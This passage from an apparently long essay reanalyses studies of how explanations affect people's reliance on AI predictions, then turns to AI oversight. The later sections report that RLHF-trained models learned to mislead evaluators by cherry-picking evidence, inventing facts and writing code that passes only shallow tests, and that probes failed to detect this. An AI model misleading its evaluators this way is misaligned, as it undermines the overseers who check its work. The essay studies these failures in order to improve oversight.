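For profile A, the printed figure is 40.75 per cent. If 84 of the 106 participants agreed, *p* is 0.792 and the formula gives 0.4075. It gives the same result if only 22 agreed, because the standard deviation is the same whichever answer was more common. The overall agreement rate of 70.64 per cent shows that the larger share is correct for every profile, since that gives 599 agreements out of 848 and any other choice gives fewer.

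After this conversion, agreement on profiles A to H was 79.2, 71.7, 78.3, 81.1, 67.0, 62.3, 63.2 and 62.3 per cent. The next table groups these figures in pairs, alongside those for the 70 regular participants.

| Profiles | Does the prediction match what education suggests? | Does the highlighted value point the same way as the prediction? | Agreement, 70 regular participants | Agreement, names hidden (recalculated) |
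|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Yes | Yes | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| C, D | No | Yes | 25.0% | 79.7% |
| E, F | No | No | 22.1% | 64.6% |
| G, H | Yes | No | 83.6% | 62.7% |

Participants who couldn't see the names agreed with the prediction 77.6 per cent of the time when the highlighted value pointed the same way (A to D), such as a high value with a high income. They agreed 63.7 per cent of the time when it pointed the other way (E to H). Hiding the names probably left them with one intuition, that a higher value means a higher income, so they were not like the alien in the thought experiment.

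This also affects how to read the comparison that isolates the explanation. With the names hidden, agreement fell by 12.7 points from A and B to G and H, compared with 7 points among regular participants. The published totals are not enough to test whether the two drops differ, and the 70 participants were a selected group who agreed with nearly everything on these profiles. Still, they reacted to the changed highlight even though they could not know that one feature was education. Their reaction must have come from the direction of the values, so the 7-point effect in the regular group may be due more to mechanism than to relevance. The design cannot separate the two, because G and H violate both.

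The recalculation also changes what the main result means. The 70 regular participants agreed with the AI more often than people with the names hidden (87.1 per cent against 69.1) on the four profiles where the prediction matched what education suggests (A, B, G and H), but far less often (23.6 per cent against 72.2) on the four where it clashed (C to F). The regular group's lower average therefore depends on the researchers' decision to make half the predictions clash with intuition. Someone who ignored the AI and judged by education alone would have agreed with 50 per cent of its predictions, close to the regular group's 54.32. If every prediction had matched intuition, the experiment would probably have found that people with intuitions follow AI more.

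Familiarity with a subject may not change how often people agree with an AI on average. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who already knew something about a claim agreed with the AI about as often as people who knew nothing about it. Without an explanation, the figures were 53.5 and 55.7 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Opposite effects could still have cancelled out in the average, with knowledge raising agreement on some claims and lowering it on others, as it did across the eight income profiles.

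## Later studies, and what follows for evaluating interpretability and overseeing AI

To learn why people follow an AI, which agreement rates don't show, Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while using one (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023). The lead author, Valerie Chen of Carnegie Mellon University, is not Chacha Chen, but her team names Chacha Chen's framework as the closest earlier work.

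Half the participants judged from census profiles whether people earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone first answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a set of LIME weights showing how much each feature or word contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it was the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose cases so that the model was right on ten of the 16.

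Participants overrode the model for three kinds of reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer itself, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored the prediction. Some disagreed with the weight the model gave a feature, which draws on intuitions about relevance and mechanism. Others drew on what they knew about AI, for instance that a model that has just failed on similar cases may fail again. This is knowledge of models more than of the task, so it doesn't fit easily into H.

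### What the examples added

On the income task, participants were right 61.1 per cent of the time alone, 60.6 per cent with feature weights and 71.1 per cent with examples. On the biography task, they were right 60.0 per cent of the time alone, 64.4 per cent with feature weights and 71.2 per cent with examples. They clearly did better than both their unaided accuracy and the model only when they had examples. The model scored 62.5 per cent on these cases. Adding up the counts that Valerie Chen and colleagues report for the two tasks shows where the difference arose.

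| Explanation | Correct answers when the model was right (130 cases) | Correct answers when the model was wrong (78 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 95 alone, 114 with AI | 31 alone, 16 with AI |
| Examples | 88 alone, 114 with AI | 38 alone, 34 with AI |

When the model was right, participants did equally well with feature weights and with examples. When it was wrong, their correct answers fell by half with feature weights, while examples did little harm.

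But the examples came with true labels, which give information about *f*, and comparing those labels with the model's predictions gives information about *z*. Copying the labels would have scored only 63 per cent on income and 60 per cent on biographies, so participants must have used a better strategy. In 23 cases the model had misclassified both examples, and in all 23 it was also wrong about the current case. Participants got 20 of these right. In the other 55 cases where the model was wrong, they got 14 right, or 25 per cent, not much better than the 21 per cent with feature weights. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from seeing whether the model was right on similar cases.

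A few participants noticed that a prediction looked unreliable when the feature weights for and against it nearly balanced. Valerie Chen and colleagues set a cut-off for such explanations, and 64 of the 208 cases met it. The model was wrong in 41 of those 64 (64 per cent), but in only 37 of the other 144 (26 per cent). Like the confidence example discussed earlier, this signal of error comes from the model alone. Participants hardly used it. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly in 9 of the 41 balanced cases and 7 of the 37 others.

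Reversing those predictions would not have worked in ordinary use either, because the researchers had deliberately included extra errors. At the income model's usual accuracy of 80.8 per cent, the same pattern implies that about 38 per cent of balanced predictions would be wrong, so reversing them all would add more errors than it removed.

The sample was small and most participants knew machine learning well, so Valerie Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The study also had no condition that showed a prediction without an explanation, so the feature weights may not have caused the lost answers. The prediction alone might have misled people just as often. Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Of the 11 who preferred feature weights, seven did better with examples.

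### Building intuitions into the explanation

A developer can collect people's intuitions beforehand instead of waiting for them to supply their own doubts. Lai, Zhang and colleagues, including Chacha Chen and Tan, tried this in *Selective Explanations* (2023) with a model that labelled film reviews positive or negative. LIME highlighted the ten words that mattered most to each prediction. People marked the words they considered relevant in ten sample reviews, and a small second model learned to predict such judgements for other words. The software then greyed out highlighted words that people would probably dismiss, such as "this" and "to". The explanation therefore contains information from H as well as from *g*.

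In the first study, 118 participants judged 20 reviews, half of which the model had misclassified. Some saw ordinary highlights and others saw highlights adjusted to their own input. Accuracy did not differ significantly. People who had to name relevant words themselves did slightly worse than the rest, perhaps because they named only 11 on average and the most common choices were all words of praise. People who instead criticised the model's highlights approved about 52 words each.

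The second study had 161 participants, and the majority view of the earlier critics determined which words to grey out. On randomly drawn reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6 per cent with ordinary highlights to 81.8 per cent with selective ones, and agreement with wrong predictions fell from 44.4 to 31.5 per cent. On the 20 reviews from the first study there was again no significant gain, so the benefit depends on which reviews people see. The benefit also depends on how often the model errs. The published totals imply that agreement with correct predictions rose from 93.6 to 95.1 per cent. If people behaved the same way at the model's normal accuracy of 85.2 per cent, they would score about 88 per cent with ordinary highlights and 91 with selective ones, a gain of three points instead of seven.

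Lai, Zhang and colleagues connect this result to the framework by treating the greyed-out words as a visible contrast between the model's reasons and human ones. But participants may have followed the colours without thinking about the model's reasoning, since on misclassified reviews greying raised the share of highlights pointing to the correct answer from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent. Following the colours works for film reviews because anyone who can read them can judge which words are relevant. A similar panel working on hotel reviews might well grey out "Chicago", even though the word helps to identify fake reviews.

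Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, applied the idea to choosing examples. Chacha Chen, Feng and Tan were among the authors. Two images that a classifier treats as close neighbours may look quite different to a person, which makes one a poor justification for the label of the other. The researchers showed crowdworkers a reference image and two candidates, and asked which candidate looked more like it. They collected 4,000 such judgements for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays, then trained a single network to minimise

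λ · (classification loss) + (1 − λ) · max( d(r, s) − d(r, t) + 1, 0 ).

Here *r* is the reference image, *s* is the candidate that people found more similar to it, *t* is the other candidate, and *d* is the distance between two images in the network's internal representation. The second term is zero only when *s* is at least 1 closer to *r* than *t* is. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives both goals equal weight.

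New participants then classified images with the help of one labelled example from each class. They did not see the model's prediction.

| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest according to an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest according to the network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

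The ordinary classifier's examples were worse than random ones for butterflies and moths, and no better for X-rays. Examples that matched human perception helped a great deal. But the ordinary classifiers alone were 97.5 and 97.3 per cent accurate, and people with no medical training were still 18 points less accurate than the classifier on X-rays. The examples also have true labels, so the gains are consistent with Theorem 2.

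Liu and colleagues raised accuracy on X-rays further, to 90.0 per cent, by pairing the nearest example from the predicted class with the furthest one from the other class. They used this pairing only to test the network, and they warn against using it in practice because it pushes people towards the prediction whether or not the prediction is right. They also reject using one model to predict and another to pick examples that look convincing, which they call persuasion rather than justification.

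In the abstract of his talk *Human-centered AI* (2024), Tan attributes the difficulty of making explanations useful to "the neglect of human interpretation" and proposes aligning explanations with human intuitions. But in his 2023 talk, he argued that people may be unable to give good explanations even for tasks where they supply the right answers, so researchers should be careful about using human explanations to train or evaluate models.

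### What a test of interpretability measures

A common way to evaluate an explanation is to test whether it helps people predict the model's output. This measures only their understanding of *g*, so a high score does not show that they can catch the model's errors.

Guo and colleagues, who judge explanations by whether they improve decisions, applied their method to an alignment audit, an inspection of a model for signs of a problem in its training. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic comments. For each test case, the auditor saw a prompt and the text that one of the models had produced from it, and had to say which model had produced the text.

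The explanation came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match a pattern people can recognise. This autoencoder had 8,192 units. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote a short description of each feature based on texts that activated it. The auditor saw descriptions of one to five of the most important features.

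For an ideal agent, the explanation's value rose with the number of features up to three, then levelled off. Three features alone came within about 4 per cent of the maximum possible improvement. The auditor's actual gain in accuracy was zero with one or two features, 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor failed to extract available information, and they suggest training as a remedy.

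The auditor in this experiment was Qwen3-14B, the same model that had written the descriptions, so the figure of 0.04 is weak evidence of how human auditors would do. In addition, its instructions were to judge whether the audited model was "toxic/harmful", which is not quite the same as judging what that model's training data contained.

The gap between 0.04 and the ideal may simply reflect missing information rather than poor reasoning. Qwen3-14B lacked the ideal agent's statistics on how often each feature occurs with each kind of model. Given a feature described as responding to insults, it could not determine whether the feature reflected toxic training data or just an insulting prompt. In the framework's terms, it lacked the relevant H, and labelled examples of both models might have helped it more than further features.

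Interpretability is also better suited to this audit than to catching wrong answers, because the auditor's question is about the model itself, and an explanation computed from the model can contain the answer. The proof that explanations are useless to an ideal agent may not apply here, because it assumes the agent could compute the explanation from the input and the output. An agent who sees only the text cannot do that if the features depend on which model is running. Theorem 2 matters again once the auditor has to judge whether a particular output is wrong.

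### When overseers cannot check the answer

Chacha Chen and colleagues' distinction between tasks extends naturally to the oversight of advanced AI, though they wrote about classification and did not discuss oversight of this kind. A person who supervises an AI on work they cannot check is doing a discovery task, so even a perfectly faithful explanation helps only as far as the person can judge the reasons it gives. Two later studies co-authored by Feng show what can happen when the explanation is written text.

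Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to check. GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's, read passages from Wikipedia, gave a verdict on each claim and explained it. Its verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time. Participants who saw the explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, about the same as the 73 per cent for those who read the passages themselves, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The results are less encouraging when the claims are split by whether the AI was right.

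| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

With a wrong explanation, people did worse than with no help. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted it. When they caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false while giving details that confirmed it. People can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but this works only on carelessly written explanations. As in the think-aloud study, no group saw a verdict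 without an explanation, so the verdict itself may account for part of the harm.

Another weakness of written explanations is that they may not describe *g* at all. LIME at least works from the model's behaviour, but GPT-3.5 would write an argument for either side of a claim on request. Given the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins, it wrote a supporting argument that repeated the false ranking and an opposing one that correctly put him fifth. A model that can argue fluently for both verdicts can write a plausible argument for its own, whether or not that argument played any part in reaching it.

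Training can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after this training. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

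After the model was trained, evaluators approved more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the reading task, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. The trained model's new habits included selecting favourable evidence, inventing quotations or facts, and writing programs with fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

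These evaluators had the relevant skills but lacked time, so they relied on rough signs of correctness, such as a coherent argument or a program that ran. Those signs are intuitions in the framework's sense, and they help only while they are correlated with the model's errors. Training a model to win approval weakens that correlation. Any method that fits explanations to human intuitions could also weaken it, unless something besides human approval, such as the true labels in the work on butterflies and X-rays, keeps the model accurate.

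Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The same method had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. A tool's success on a deliberately planted problem is therefore weak evidence that it will detect a problem that arose unintentionally.

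### Giving overseers more to go on

Oversight is still possible, because overseers need not depend on explanations computed from the model alone. Confidence scores can direct them to doubtful cases, which is useful if they can pass those cases to someone better informed. But the think-aloud study suggests that such signals have to be obvious, since participants overlooked the one in the feature weights. They made much better use of the model's record on similar cases. Guo and colleagues note that even a statement of the model's overall accuracy, with no information about the particular case, can help if it prompts people to rely on their own information when the model is weak.

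Independent evidence also helps, but the experiment by Si and colleagues shows that an explanation can undercut it. When the AI was wrong, people who read only the passages were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for those who also saw the AI's explanation. The study did not test whether that difference was significant. Showing arguments for both sides removed most of the over-reliance, but lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when the AI was right. An overseer might do better to examine the evidence before seeing the AI's verdict, though the experiment did not test that order.

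Another proposal is to make answers easy to verify. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only if they let people check the AI's recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can also help indirectly, by drawing out what a person already knows or can see in the input. The two views are compatible in practice, because a proof or a pointer to the decisive sentence in a document may give an ideal reasoner no new information but can still save a busy person hours.

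The result then depends on how much the check covers. The evaluators in the programming study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full benchmark has about 34 per problem. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing just the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. The model learned to write programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed on other inputs.
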